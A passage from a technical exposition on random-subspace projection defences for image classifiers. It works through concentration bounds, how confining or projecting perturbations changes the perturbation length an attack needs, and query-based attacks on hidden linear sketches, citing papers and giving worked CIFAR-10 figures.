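| Theorem 7.1, version 1 | 1.89 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the last line is empty. It would be nearly empty even without the leading factor of 2, at 0.95. Version 2 does slightly better. For this form the mean square of the relevant gradient term is k(d−k)/(d(d+2)), and with the printed constant of 32e²/ln 2 the bound comes to 1.6. (Substituting into the paper's own general theorem seems to give twice that constant in the t² term, and a bound of 1.8.)

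A larger image alone would not help. For a 50% excess, the t² term is close to k/4 whatever d is, so the version 1 bound drops below 1 only when k exceeds 512e², or about 3,800, which is more than the number of dimensions in a CIFAR-10 image. To match the seven-in-ten-million figure, k would have to be about 81,000. The bound is easy to tighten somewhat, because the gradient of f is 2MA in the full space and its mean square is exactly 4‖M‖²_HS/d. Using this in the proof halves C, but k must still exceed about 1,900.

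When k is much smaller than d, the surviving energy has variance of about 2k/d², and a bell curve with that variance has the exponent d²t²/(4k). Version 1 has the exponent d²t²/(1364k), which depends on d, k and t in the same way but is smaller by a factor of about 340. For the Lipschitz bound on the length, the corresponding factor is about 8.

If M has no negative eigenvalues, f is the square of a Lipschitz function, so taking the square root works for any such M. For small upward deviations, this gives an exponent of about d²t²/(32 tr(M)‖M‖_op). The theorem gives a stronger bound only if tr(M)‖M‖_op is more than about 43 times ‖M‖²_HS, which requires a few large eigenvalues among very many small ones. For the surviving energy and the overlap, the non-zero eigenvalues are all equal, so tr(M)‖M‖_op equals ‖M‖²_HS. In the overlap example above, version 1 gives a bound of 0.29, compared with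 2 in 10 million from the smoothness bound.

The theorem is more useful when M has eigenvalues of both signs, as a Hessian often does, because f is then not a squared length and has no convenient exact distribution. It is also more useful in very high dimensions if the question concerns an absolute amount of energy rather than a relative excess. With d = 400,000 and k = 300, version 1 proves that a perturbation has less than a one-in-a-million chance of keeping 5 percentage points more of its energy than it does on average, although Dasgupta and Gupta's bound is still far stronger in this case.

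Vu and Wang (2013), in *Random Weighted Projections, Random Quadratic Forms and Random Eigenvectors*, fix the subspace and let the vector be random, with coordinates that need not be independent. Their setting therefore covers random noise even when the defender's subspace is not uniformly distributed, but it does not cover an optimised perturbation. They quote an earlier lemma by Tao and Vu for independent bounded entries, which applies to noise that shifts every pixel value by the same amount, up or down at random. With its stated constants, the lemma limits the chance of a 50% energy excess only when k exceeds about 365,000. Vu and Wang say those constants are arbitrary and do not try to improve them. Large constants are common in this literature, where the main aim is usually the correct rate of growth.

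### Distances between subspaces

Proposition 7.3 of Götze and Sambale's 2022 preprint, which they derive from the theorem, needs care. It concerns the distance from a random k-dimensional subspace to a fixed subspace F, defined as the square root of the sum of the squared distances from each column of A to F. According to the proposition, this distance concentrates around k/√d. However, the proof appears to equate the distance from a column a to F with ‖P_F a‖, the length of a's projection onto F. The distance is ‖a − P_F a‖, the length of the component of a orthogonal to F.

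In high dimensions, a single random direction (k = 1) is nearly perpendicular to any fixed line, so its distance from the line is close to 1, whereas k/√d would give a distance close to 0. In our example, k/√d is 5.4, but the distance is typically √(k(1 − k/d)), or about 16.5.

Lemma 7.4 of the same paper avoids the problem. For any fixed matrix M, it shows that the length of M vec(A) stays close to ‖M‖_HS/√d:

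Pr(|‖M vec(A)‖ − ‖M‖_HS/√d| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(d−2)t² / (C‖M‖²_op)), with C = 384e²/ln 2 ≈ 4,094.

Putting k copies of P_F into M gives the projected length, and putting in k copies of I − P_F gives the distance. If only upward deviations matter, the plain Lipschitz bound gives the same guarantee with 8 in place of 4,094, because the average length is at most ‖M‖_HS/√d.

### Covering every direction in the subspace

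All the bounds so far concern one number per draw. For curvature, we want to control wᵀAᵀHAw for all unit vectors w at once, including one that someone picks after seeing A. This means showing that the k-by-k matrix AᵀHA is close to tr(H)/d times the identity in operator norm. If it is, every direction in the random subspace has curvature close to the average over the whole space.

Huang (2014), in *Mesoscopic Perturbations of Large Random Matrices*, gives a short proof:

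1. Fix a unit vector w. Then Aw is uniformly distributed on the sphere in d dimensions, so the curvature along it misses the average by more than ξ/3 with probability at most C exp(−cdξ²), where C and c depend on the size of H.
2. Choose a net of at most 7^k unit vectors such that every unit w lies within 1/3 of one of them. By the union bound, the curvature misses by more than ξ/3 somewhere on the net with probability at most 7^k × C exp(−cdξ²).
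3. Moving from any w to the nearest net point changes the deviation by at most two thirds of its maximum over all directions. That maximum is therefore at most three times the largest deviation on the net, which is ξ.

This net is small enough to use because it covers only the sphere inside the subspace, not the whole sphere in d dimensions. It multiplies the bound on the failure probability by 7^k, which a slightly larger ξ offsets. The exponent cdξ² must exceed k ln 7, so the achievable accuracy is of order √(k/d).

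Shmalo (2026), in *Mesoscopic Rectangular Spikes Under Subspace Local Laws*, states the result in that form, with an error of C‖H‖_op√(k/d) plus a margin u and a failure probability of at most C exp(−cdu²/‖H‖²_op). He also explains that if the failure probability for one vector falls only as a power of d, the net argument works only for k of order log d. If that probability is exponentially small, k can grow at any rate slower than d.

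Poirion, Pokutta and Takeda (2026), in *Random-Subspace Frank-Wolfe over Strongly Convex Sets*, keep the Hilbert–Schmidt norm as well. They first subtract the average curvature, writing H₀ = H − (tr(H)/d)I. With probability at least 1 − η, their error is at most a constant times

(‖H₀‖_HS/d) √(k + ln(2/η)) + (‖H₀‖_op/d) (k + ln(2/η)).

When H₀ has only a few large eigenvalues and k is small, this is much smaller than an error of order √(k/d).

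These results leave C unspecified. *The Empirical Spectral Distribution of i.i.d. Random Matrices with Random Perturbations* (2024) quotes a version with numbers, in which the error exceeds

8(t‖H‖_op + √t‖H‖_HS) / (d(1 − 2√(t/d)))

with probability at most 3 exp(2.2k − t). For our CIFAR-10 example, with k = 300, a one-in-a-million failure rate needs t of about 675, and the first term alone is then 28 times ‖H‖_op. This is useless, since no direction in the subspace can have more curvature than the whole space does. The bound is informative for larger images and smaller subspaces. Take a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, so that d = 150,528, and suppose half the eigenvalues of H are +1 and half are −1. In a random subspace of ten dimensions, the curvature then lies between −0.13 and 0.13 in every direction, except with probability one in a million.

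The two 2026 papers apply their bounds to problems other than defence. Shmalo studies a large noisy data matrix with a growing number of planted signal directions. When these directions are random, the compression bound shows that the noise looks nearly the same from every direction in the signal subspace, which lets him work out which signals stand out from the noise and how accurately they can be recovered from the data. Poirion and colleagues speed up the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly minimises a linear approximation of the objective over the allowed set. Their version searches only a random slice of the set at each step. Curvature limits the safe step length, and within a random slice the largest curvature is close to the average, so the method can take longer steps. In a test on particle-physics data, the smallest curvature constant that kept the objective from rising was 100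 for the full method and 1 for the random slices.

Unlike the bounds for a single fixed perturbation, the operator-norm bound holds against an attacker who has seen the subspace and chooses the worst direction inside it. It instead requires H to be independent of the sampled subspace. A classifier trained before the defender samples the subspace meets this condition at any input chosen in advance. The classifiers in Carbone and colleagues' ensemble do not, because each one's curvature can adapt to its own random matrix during training.

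## Does a smaller perturbation mean a safer decision?

A random projection from d dimensions to k shortens a fixed perturbation to about √(k/d) of its length. Whether the decision changes, however, depends on how far the perturbation moves the classifier's score compared with how far the score was from changing sign. If the attacker has to stay inside a random subspace while the classifier receives the rest of the input intact, the perturbation needs to be about √(d/k) times longer than usual. But if the defender projects the whole input, the evidence for the right answer shrinks too, and an attacker who knows the subspace can succeed with a shorter perturbation than before.

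### An attacker confined to the subspace

A linear classifier with two classes assigns the class by the sign of w·x + b. This score changes fastest along w, by ‖w‖ per unit of length, so the distance to the boundary is r* = |w·x + b|/‖w‖. If an attacker is confined to a subspace with projector P, the best direction is Pw, which changes the score by only ‖Pw‖ per unit of length. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is therefore ‖w‖/‖Pw‖ times as long. If w does not depend on the random draw of the subspace, the beta law applies to w as it does to a fixed perturbation, and this ratio is close to √(d/k).

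Fawzi and colleagues prove the same result for linear classifiers with any number of classes. With d = 3,072, k = 300 and ten classes, their bounds give a 99% probability that the confined attacker needs a perturbation between 2.7 and 3.9 times r*. The central value, √(3072/300), is 3.2.

Because of the square root, an attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one, r*, and this may still be invisible in a photograph. Purely random noise is the case k = 1. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the noise must be roughly 390 times as long as r* to change the classifier's decision. This explains why classifiers can tolerate a good deal of ordinary noise even when tiny adversarial changes can fool them.

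### When the boundary is curved

A neural network's decision boundary can bend, so the theorem for nonlinear classifiers needs a condition on curvature. At each point on the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. They define the curvature κ as one divided by the smallest radius among all these balls. A flat boundary has κ = 0, and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R.

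The condition is

κr ≤ (0.2/ζ) × k/d,

where r is the distance to the boundary with the competing class and ζ is a correction that approaches 1 as k grows. It has to hold for every class whose boundary is near enough to matter. The confined attacker then needs between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/k)·r*, with some further allowance for the randomness of the draw.

The factor k/d comes from the length of the confined perturbation, which is √(d/k)·r*. Nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary. Over a distance s in that direction, a boundary of curvature κ bends by about κs²/2, which here is κr*² × d/(2k). The flat approximation holds only if this bend is small compared with r*, so κr* must be small compared with k/d. In the CIFAR-10 example, with a 1% risk of failure, the radius of curvature must be at least 77 times the distance to the boundary, and smaller subspaces require a still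 flatter boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues could not measure κ directly in so many dimensions, so they tested the prediction on four image classifiers: the small network LeNet on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet, which contains full-size photographs. For 1,000 images per network, each with its own random subspace, they searched for the shortest successful perturbation within the subspace and the shortest without that restriction. The ratio of the restricted length to the unrestricted length, divided by √(d/k), should be 1. The averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10, even when the subspace had a hundredth of the dimensions.

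Some of the excess over 1 comes from the random choice of subspace. For a two-class linear classifier with k = 8, about a hundredth of the dimensions of an MNIST digit, the beta law predicts an average of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 1.05 and 0.34 measured for LeNet on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the law predicts an average of 1.025, but LeNet averaged 1.10, so the random choice explains only part of the excess. The rest could come from curvature in the decision boundaries or from a search that did not always find the shortest perturbation. In two-dimensional slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except where the regions of three classes met, and the theorem allows bends there because it treats the classes in pairs. But a slice can miss a sharp bend in another direction, so the measured ratios are better evidence than the slices.

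### How success depends on the size of the subspace

A minimum perturbation length describes only one image. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured how many images an attacker can cause a classifier to get wrong with perturbations limited to size ε. They used projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly steps in the direction of greater loss and pulls the perturbation back within the limit. For each image they drew a new subspace and ran 16 steps inside it. The classifiers were a small network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet.

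For an ℓp limit with p above one, success depended almost entirely on the single quantity

ε × (k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Restricting an attacker to a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input reduces an ℓ2 limit of ε to an effective limit of ε√(k/d), in agreement with Fawzi and colleagues. It reduces an ℓ∞ limit of ε to εk/d, so it weakens an ℓ∞ attack more. The subspaces in nearly all these experiments were random subsets of the input's entries. For such subsets, a linear classifier shows why the exponent changes. The best ℓ∞ attack moves each available entry by ε against the sign of its weight wᵢ, so its effect is ε times the sum of the available |wᵢ|. On average, a random subset of k entries contains k/d of the sum over all entries. An attacker who can change only 300 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 entries would need an ℓ∞ limit 10.2 times as large to have the same effect, compared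 with 3.2 times for ℓ2.

The ℓ∞ rule should not be applied to uniformly random subspaces, because its derivation requires coordinates that preserve the ℓ∞ norm. Godfrey and colleagues tested uniform subspaces only on MNIST with an ℓ2 limit, where the results resembled those for subsets of pixels. They also report that attack success falls substantially only when k/d drops below about 10%. This figure must depend on the perturbation limits they tried, since the formula contains no threshold. An attacker can lose most of the dimensions and still succeed if ε is large enough, but not if the attack barely succeeds with all of them.

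They conclude that attacking within k dimensions is much like attacking a classifier whose inputs have only k dimensions. However, comparing distortion across dimensions requires care over units. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial distortion falls as image resolution rises. On its VegSeed images, the mean squared change needed to cause any error fell about fifteenfold between resolutions of 64 and 400. This measure is an average per entry, and the larger images have 39 times as many entries. The total length of the perturbation therefore rose by a factor of about 1.6, even though the change to each pixel became harder to see.

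### Subspaces that reach the gradient

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, state what makes a subspace useful to an attacker. At most inputs, it has to contain a reasonable share of the gradient of the score, the direction in which the score changes fastest. They call a subspace (α, η)-viable if the projection of the unit gradient has length at least α, except with probability η. Their lemma says that a uniformly random subspace is viable with

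α = √(k/d) − t and η = 2exp(−t²d/2),

for any t between 0 and √(k/d). In the CIFAR-10 example, taking t = 0.05 guarantees a length of 0.26 except with probability 4.3%. (The beta law puts that probability below 0.03%.)

For a linear classifier, this gives a lower bound on the share of inputs that an attacker can flip. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 independent standard normal entries, so a typical input has length 100, and the boundary passes through the origin. Perturbations of length 10 within a random 100-dimensional subspace can change the answer for about 68% of inputs, because they can move an input up to about one unit towards the boundary.

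For smooth nonlinear scores, the margin that an attacker is guaranteed to overcome is half that in the linear case. Define the margin as the score divided by the length of its gradient. Suppose the gradient has length at least β at most inputs and changes by no more than L per unit of distance. Then perturbations of length ε ≤ αβ/L fool at least the share of inputs whose margin is below αε/2, minus the probability that the subspace keeps less than a fraction α of the gradient's length and the probability that the gradient is shorter than β. The proof takes a single step along the projected gradient and checks that curvature cannot undo the progress. The limit on ε is necessary because, if the region the attacker wants to reach is a ball, an attacker confined to a subspace may miss it however far they go.

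In the earlier version of the paper, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) tested a one-step gradient attack inside random subspaces, using simulated data and MNIST restricted to the digits 0 and 8. The measured fooling rates were close to the bounds. Dohmatob and colleagues also cite SimBA, an existing attack on ImageNet classifiers that succeeded more than 98.6% of the time while perturbing as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000.

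All of this concerns an attacker who is limited in which perturbations they can add. A projection defence does not impose that limit, so the attacker can still add any δ to the input, and the defender then discards dimensions.

### What changes when the defender projects the input

Keep the linear classifier, with b = 0 for simplicity, and let it answer according to the sign of w·Px. For an attacked input the score is

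w·P(x + δ) = w·Px + w·Pδ.

The average of P over all uniform draws is k/d times the identity matrix. So for w, x and δ chosen before the draw, the two terms average (k/d)w·x and (k/d)w·δ, which means the signal and the attack shrink by the same factor on average. If adding δ to x reverses the sign of w·x, it also reverses the sign of the average projected score.

This factor is k/d, not the √(k/d) that applies to lengths, because the score depends only on the component of Pδ along w. If a perturbation points exactly opposite to w, projection shortens it by a factor of √(k/d) and also turns it away from that direction, which reduces its component along w by another factor of √(k/d). The component of x along w shrinks in the same way.

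An attacker who knows P does better by aiming against Pw. The classifier's effective weight vector is now Pw, since w·Px = Pw·x, and the distance to its boundary is

|w·Px| / ‖Pw‖ ≈ (k/d)|w·x| / (√(k/d)‖w‖) = √(k/d)·r*.

With k = 300 that is 0.31r*, so the projection has brought the boundary about three times closer. The typical values for the different cases are:

| Situation | Score on the clean input | Change in score per unit length of attack | Length needed, k = 300 |
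|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | w·x | ‖w‖ | r* |
| Input intact, attacker confined to the subspace | w·x | √(k/d)‖w‖ | 3.2r* |
| Input projected, attack aimed at w | (k/d)w·x | (k/d)‖w‖ | r* |
| Input projected, attack aimed at Pw | (k/d)w·x | √(k/d)‖w‖ | 0.31r* |

The second and fourth rows involve the same attack directions and the same effect per unit of length. The required lengths differ by a factor of d/k, or about ten, because the fourth classifier has only a tenth of the evidence to overcome. Multiplying the projected input by d/k does not help, since it multiplies the attack as well. (A classifier with b ≠ 0 does need this rescaling, or b would outweigh everything else.)

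Individual draws vary around these averages, so a fixed perturbation that succeeds on average will fail on some draws, but the same variation also causes errors on clean inputs. Suppose the angle between x and w has a cosine of 0.1 and the attacker adds a perturbation of length 2r* against w, which turns x into its mirror image across the boundary. The unprojected classifier is wrong on the attacked input. The projected classifier gets it right in about 3.5% of draws, but also gets the clean input wrong in about 3.5% of draws. Averaging the scores over many draws removes the variation, but it also restores the original classifier, as averaging projected images does.

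### The cost in accuracy

To see how often projection alone changes the answer, we need the spread of w·Px. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, a study of how much the internal states of language models reveal about their inputs, gives a variance formula that covers it. Bell states the formula for matrices with no negative eigenvalues, but the proof does not need that restriction. Let w and x have length one, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Then w·Px has

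mean = ck/d, variance = k(d−k)(1 + c² − 2c²/d) / (d(d−1)(d+2)).

For d = 3,072 and k = 300, the mean is 0.098c and the standard deviation is about 0.0054. The mean equals three standard deviations when c ≈ 0.167. Even without an attack, any input with a smaller cosine is within three standard deviations of being misclassified. When k is much smaller than d, this threshold is close to 3/√k, so it depends mainly on the dimension of the subspace.

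A cosine of 0.167 is hard to reach. For a linear classifier with b = 0, the cosine equals r*/‖x‖, the distance to the boundary as a fraction of the input's length. A CIFAR-10 image in which every value is 0.5 has length 27.7, so r* would have to be at least 4.6, and the inputs that most need protection are much closer to the boundary. If r* is 1.74, the length of a perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 allowance, then c is 0.063 and the projection flips the answer in about 13% of draws. Subtracting the average image from the data first would shorten x and raise the cosines, but it would not change the dependence on k.

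Kabán and Durrant (2017), in *Structure-aware error bounds for linear classification with the zero-one loss*, derive an exact flip probability for projection matrices with independent normal entries, which closely approximate uniform subspaces when k is much smaller than d. After a change of variable, their integral is the probability that a Beta(k/2, k/2) variable falls below (1 − c)/2. This probability does not depend on d. For c = 0.1 and k = 300, it is about 4%, slightly above the 3.5% for a true projector. Their simpler bound, exp(−kc²/2), gives 22%. The defender would have to keep about 540 dimensions to bring the exact flip rate at this cosine down to 1%.

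### Distances survive in GPT-2, but predictions do not

Bell's measurements on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, show the same mismatch between distances and decisions in a trained network. The projections act on the model's hidden state, a list of 768 numbers, halfway through its layers. Bell defines each text's margin as the distance between the hidden state produced by appending the true next token (a word or part of one) and the closest hidden state that a different token would have produced. Because the margin compares two internal states, it does not directly measure the distance to a decision boundary.

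In a separate test, Bell replaced the hidden state with its projection, ran the remaining layers, and checked whether the model's top prediction changed.

| Dimensions kept (of 768) | √(k/d) | Share of the median margin retained | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20.4% | 18.9% | 5.7% |
| 64 | 28.9% | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| 128 | 40.8% | 40.8% | 9.4% |
| 256 | 57.7% | 59.1% | 1.0% |

The retained margins are all within two percentage points of √(k/d). Averaging guarantees only that they should not be much larger, because another token may become the closest after projection. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives reason to expect that they are not much smaller either, since the set of alternatives is finite. Yet even with a third of the dimensions and well over half the margin retained, the model almost never makes the same prediction, because the later layers had been trained on complete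 hidden states and could not use the projected ones.

### What retraining can and cannot change

A defender can avoid much of this damage by training the classifier on projected data. Kabán and Durrant bound the error of a linear classifier trained this way on N examples. Apart from a constant, the bound has two parts: the average flip probability of the best classifier in the full space, divided by an accepted risk q, and a term of order √((k + ln(1/q))/N) for learning from limited data. With q = 5%, an average flip probability of 0.1% contributes 2% to the bound. The second part depends on k instead of the usual d, so projection may even improve accuracy when training examples are scarce. The guarantee covers only clean inputs drawn from the same source as the training data, so it does not apply to attacks.

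Retraining also changes the effect of attacks designed for the old classifier. Let g be the unit direction in which the new classifier's score changes fastest. The new classifier takes only Px as input, so g lies in the subspace, and its cosine with the old weight vector w is at most ‖Pw‖/‖w‖, or about √(k/d). A perturbation of length s designed for the old classifier runs along w, so it moves the new score by no more than a perturbation of length √(k/d)·s along g.

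Suppose the retrained classifier's boundary is 0.5 away from some image, with k = 300, and that the score is roughly linear over that distance. An attack copied from the old classifier must be at least 1.6 long to succeed, while one designed for the new classifier needs a length of only 0.5. Copied perturbations of length 1.5 would all fail, so a test using them would make the defence look three times as strong as it is. Nguyen and colleagues' early test measures this kind of transfer. Poor transfer is useful against an attacker who cannot examine or query the new classifier, but it does not mean that the boundary is farther away.

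Projection also lowers the limit on how far images can be from the decision boundary. If a classifier correctly labels two clean images from different classes, the predicted class changes somewhere on the line between them, so at least one of the images is within half their separation of the boundary. For the earlier pair of images 10 units apart, projection to 300 dimensions lowers that limit from 5 to about 1.6, whatever classifier the defender trains on the projected data. Subspaces aligned with the differences between classes can preserve more of the separation, but a uniformly random subspace seldom does.

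An ordinary network's r* is usually well below this ceiling, so a retrained network could still have a larger r* than the undefended one it replaces. The improvement would then come from the training, and the ceiling for a network trained the same way on unprojected images would be about three times as high.

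## What happens when the attacker knows the subspace or can query the model?

An attacker who knows the subspace can place the whole perturbation inside it, and projection then removes nothing. Keeping the subspace secret helps only while attackers can learn little from the model's outputs. If the classifier returns confidence scores, an attacker can find a damaging direction within a few thousand queries. Drawing a new subspace for every input is a better defence because the attacker cannot know the subspace in advance. But the attacker can still optimise the perturbation against the average over all draws, and for a classifier trained without projection this recovers the original attack.

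### Two orders of quantifiers

Let s be the share of a perturbation's energy that the defender is willing to let through, such as 14.6% in the CIFAR-10 example (d = 3,072, k = 300). Two guarantees are easy to confuse:

For each δ: Pr_P(‖Pδ‖² ≤ s‖δ‖²) ≥ 1 − q.

Pr_P(‖Pδ‖² ≤ s‖δ‖² for every δ) ≥ 1 − q.

In compressed sensing, the reconstruction of signals from a few linear measurements, these are called "for each" and "for all" guarantees (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012, *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*). Dasgupta and Gupta's bound proves the "for each" version here with q below one in a million. In the "for all" version, the probability on the left is exactly zero for any s below 1, whatever the choice of k, because the projection leaves perturbations inside the subspace unchanged, and a better inequality can't change that.

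### When the limit applies to each pixel

A vector inside the subspace may break an ℓ∞ limit, which requires every entry of δ to be at most ε in magnitude. An attacker could scale a typical vector from the subspace until its largest entry equals ε, but this is a poor choice because a few large entries limit the scaling and most entries stay small. In the CIFAR-10 example with ε = 8/255, the scaled vector has a length of only about 0.47.

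A better method is to pick any unit vector u in the subspace and set every entry of δ to +ε or −ε, matching the sign of the corresponding entry of u. Since u lies in the subspace,

‖Pδ‖ ≥ u·Pδ = u·δ = ε(|u₁| + … + |u_d|).

Each entry of a random unit vector is approximately normal with variance 1/d, so its absolute value averages √(2/(πd)). The sum of the absolute values is therefore close to √(2d/π), or 0.80√d, and varies little. For d = 3,072, it is about 44, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The surviving length is therefore at least about 0.8ε√d, compared with about ε√k for a perturbation with random signs.

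In the example, the surviving length is 1.39 for an attacker who knows P and 0.54 for one who doesn't, out of a maximum of 1.74. Knowing P therefore lets the attacker keep at least 64% of the energy instead of 9.8%. Replacing u with the direction of Pδ and taking signs again cannot reduce the surviving length, so 0.8 of the maximum length is a lower bound on what this attacker can keep.

The attacker can use the same method to shift the classifier's score, which surviving the projection doesn't guarantee. For the linear classifier w·Px, taking u along Pw moves the score by about 0.8ε√d‖Pw‖, or 0.8ε√k‖w‖. If the entries of w are roughly normal, an attacker who doesn't know P and uses the signs of w moves the score by about 0.8εk‖w‖/√d on average. Knowing the subspace therefore increases the shift by a factor of √(d/k), about 3.2 here, the same as under an ℓ2 limit.

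### A fixed subspace that the attacker cannot see

Suppose the defender draws one subspace, keeps it secret and answers queries. If the linear classifier returns its score, an attacker can find Pw without learning the subspace itself, by querying d inputs that each have a single non-zero entry. Each score gives one entry of Pw. This takes 3,072 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, after which the attacker can use the shorter perturbation of about 0.31r* from the previous section.

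A neural network takes more work because its gradient changes from input to input. An attacker can get the gradient at one image with d + 1 queries by changing each input value slightly and recording the change in score. Every such gradient lies in the hidden subspace, so the gradients at 300 different images would normally span it, which would take about 922,000 queries. In practice, attackers use far fewer queries because they try random directions and stop once the answer changes. Attacks usually need more queries when the service returns only labels, because each answer carries less information.

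A defender might respond by rounding the scores, adding noise to them, or retraining the classifier while keeping the subspace. Theoretical computer scientists have studied how much such measures can help in a simpler task, where an algorithm must estimate the length of a high-dimensional vector x from only a lower-dimensional projection Aᵀx, called a linear sketch.

Hardt and Woodruff proved the first general attack. The algorithm only has to say whether x is short (length at most 1) or long (length at least B), and it may use any rule and unlimited computing time. The attacker sees the answers but neither the matrix nor the summaries, and proceeds as follows:

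1. Send random normal vectors and keep those that the algorithm calls long. The algorithm has access only to the part of each vector inside the subspace, so the vectors it calls long have slightly more energy there on average. Hardt and Woodruff prove that at some variance of the queries this excess is large enough to use.
2. Stack the kept vectors as the rows of a matrix and compute its top singular vector, the direction in which the rows jointly have the most energy. This direction lies almost entirely inside the hidden subspace.
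3. Repeat with queries that nearly avoid the directions already found. After at most k rounds only a few unknown dimensions remain, and the algorithm makes mistakes at a constant rate.

The attack works on any matrix with k up to d − O(log(dB)), so keeping nearly all the dimensions gives no protection. The number of queries is polynomial in k and B, but the theorem does not give a usable figure.

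When the algorithm simply reports the length of the summary, the attack is much cheaper. Woodruff and Zhou show that for matrices with normal entries, a number of queries proportional to k is both necessary and sufficient. Their attack uses differences of squared lengths. For an exact projector the calculation is especially simple:

½(‖P(x + eᵢ)‖² − ‖Px‖² − ‖Peᵢ‖²) = (Px)ᵢ,

where eᵢ has a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. Anyone who could query surviving lengths would therefore obtain Px, a vector inside the subspace, from 2d + 1 queries (6,145 for a CIFAR-10 image). *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) lists an earlier attack of this size, by Cherapanamjeri and Nelson, on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform with its standard estimator.

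Algorithms that hide their randomness withstand more adaptive queries. One such algorithm splits the sketch into independent blocks, estimates the length from each, and returns a noisy median, so that no single answer depends much on any one block. These methods come from differential privacy and withstand on the order of k² adaptive queries at constant accuracy, up to logarithmic factors. *The Cost of Compression* (Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) gives an attack that uses about k² queries, all of which the attacker can choose in advance. However, the attack is guaranteed only to either make the algorithm fail along the way or produce an input that defeats the best estimator for those queries, which may not be the estimator in use.

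*No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) removed that gap. In its setting, the algorithm answering the queries is given the matrix, the attack and the distribution of every query, and may change its rule after each answer. The attacker can still force a batch of queries on which nearly half the answers are wrong, which is nearly the error rate of random guessing. Each query mixes a signal with random noise, and the attacker uses correlations between the answers and the noise to reshape the noise until it hides the signal. At relative accuracy α, the attack takes on the order of k + α²k² log(2 + α²k) queries, so it needs fewer queries when the answers are more accurate.

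| Source | Sketch and task | Main condition | Adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and Woodruff | Any matrix, short or long | k ≤ d − O(log(dB)) | Polynomial in k and B |
| Woodruff and Zhou | Normal entries, plain length | d at least a constant times k | Order k |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Any matrix, length | d at least about k² | About k², in one batch |
| Cohen and Stemmer | Any matrix, length | d > 40k | About k² log k at constant accuracy |

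Related attacks cover integer matrices and inputs. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (2025) gives an attack on algorithms that estimate vector lengths, using a number of queries polynomial in k log d. *A Strong Separation for Adversarially Robust ℓ₀ Estimation for Linear Sketches* (2024) gives one on algorithms that estimate how many entries are non-zero, using about k⁸ queries.

These query counts do not carry over directly to image classifiers. In the CIFAR-10 example, Cohen and Stemmer's condition d > 40k allows a subspace of at most 76 dimensions, not 300. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels satisfies the condition with k = 300, but a single round then takes at least 576,000 queries with the constants in their proof, which they did not try to reduce. The task also differs, because a classifier can be accurate without estimating lengths. The mechanism does carry over, because black-box attacks on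 trained classifiers also weight random perturbations by the model's answers and average them. Cohen and Stemmer conclude that a defender with a fixed compressive layer should consider replacing it periodically and adding noise to the answers.

### Whole-number inputs and limited computing power

Digital images can take only certain values, and attackers have limited time. Bogdanov and colleagues ask whether these limits restore the Johnson–Lindenstrauss guarantee when the matrix is public. They study a matrix with independent normal entries and inputs whose d entries are whole numbers between −B and B. The attacker wants a non-zero input whose projected length is κ times what is typical for that input, with κ as small as possible.

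Inputs with κ of about (2B+1)^(−d/k) exist. The best efficient method they found reaches only about √(k/d)/B, apart from logarithmic factors. They give two kinds of evidence that it is hard to do much better:

- The good solutions are arranged in a way that blocks online algorithms, which fix the entries of x one at a time as they read the columns of the matrix. The proof assumes that the algorithm commits to the approximate length of x in advance.
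- If certain standard lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no polynomial-time algorithm can get κ far below 1/(B√d). This holds when d and B are at most polynomial in k.

The difference between two ordinary digital images has B = 255. With the CIFAR-10 values of d and k, and ignoring the unspecified constants, inputs with κ near 10⁻²⁸ exist, but an efficient attacker can only get κ down to about 0.001. This gap is enough to build hash functions that resist a computationally limited attacker, although their guarantee allows large distortions of distance.

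The result matters most when an attacker is looking for two visibly different images that become nearly identical after projection. An attacker who wants a small perturbation to survive projection has the opposite goal, and the restriction to whole numbers doesn't hinder them. The sign perturbation from the ℓ∞ calculation moves every colour value up or down by exactly eight steps, so it is a whole-number vector, and computing it takes one pass over the pixels.

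### A new subspace for every input

With fresh draws the attacker cannot know P when choosing δ. But an attacker who has a copy of the model can simulate as many draws as they like. Let the undefended score have gradient g, with length one, and let the attacker average N projected copies:

ḡ = (P₁g + … + P_N g)/N.

Each projected copy has an average component of k/d along g, and the rest of it points in a random perpendicular direction. Averaging leaves the component along g unchanged while the perpendicular parts partly cancel. To see how quickly, note that the average squared length of ḡ is

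(1/N)(k/d) + (1 − 1/N)(k/d)².

The 1/N term comes from multiplying each copy by itself. The other comes from pairs of independent copies, whose inner product averages (k/d)². Dividing the squared component along g by this total gives the approximate squared cosine of the angle between ḡ and g:

cos² ≈ N / (N + d/k − 1).

For a linear classifier, an attack along ḡ needs a length of r*/cos to bring the average projected score to zero. With d/k = 10 the figures are:

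| Simulated draws (N) | Cosine with the true direction | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2r* |
| 10 | 0.73 | 1.4r* |
| 100 | 0.96 | 1.04r* |

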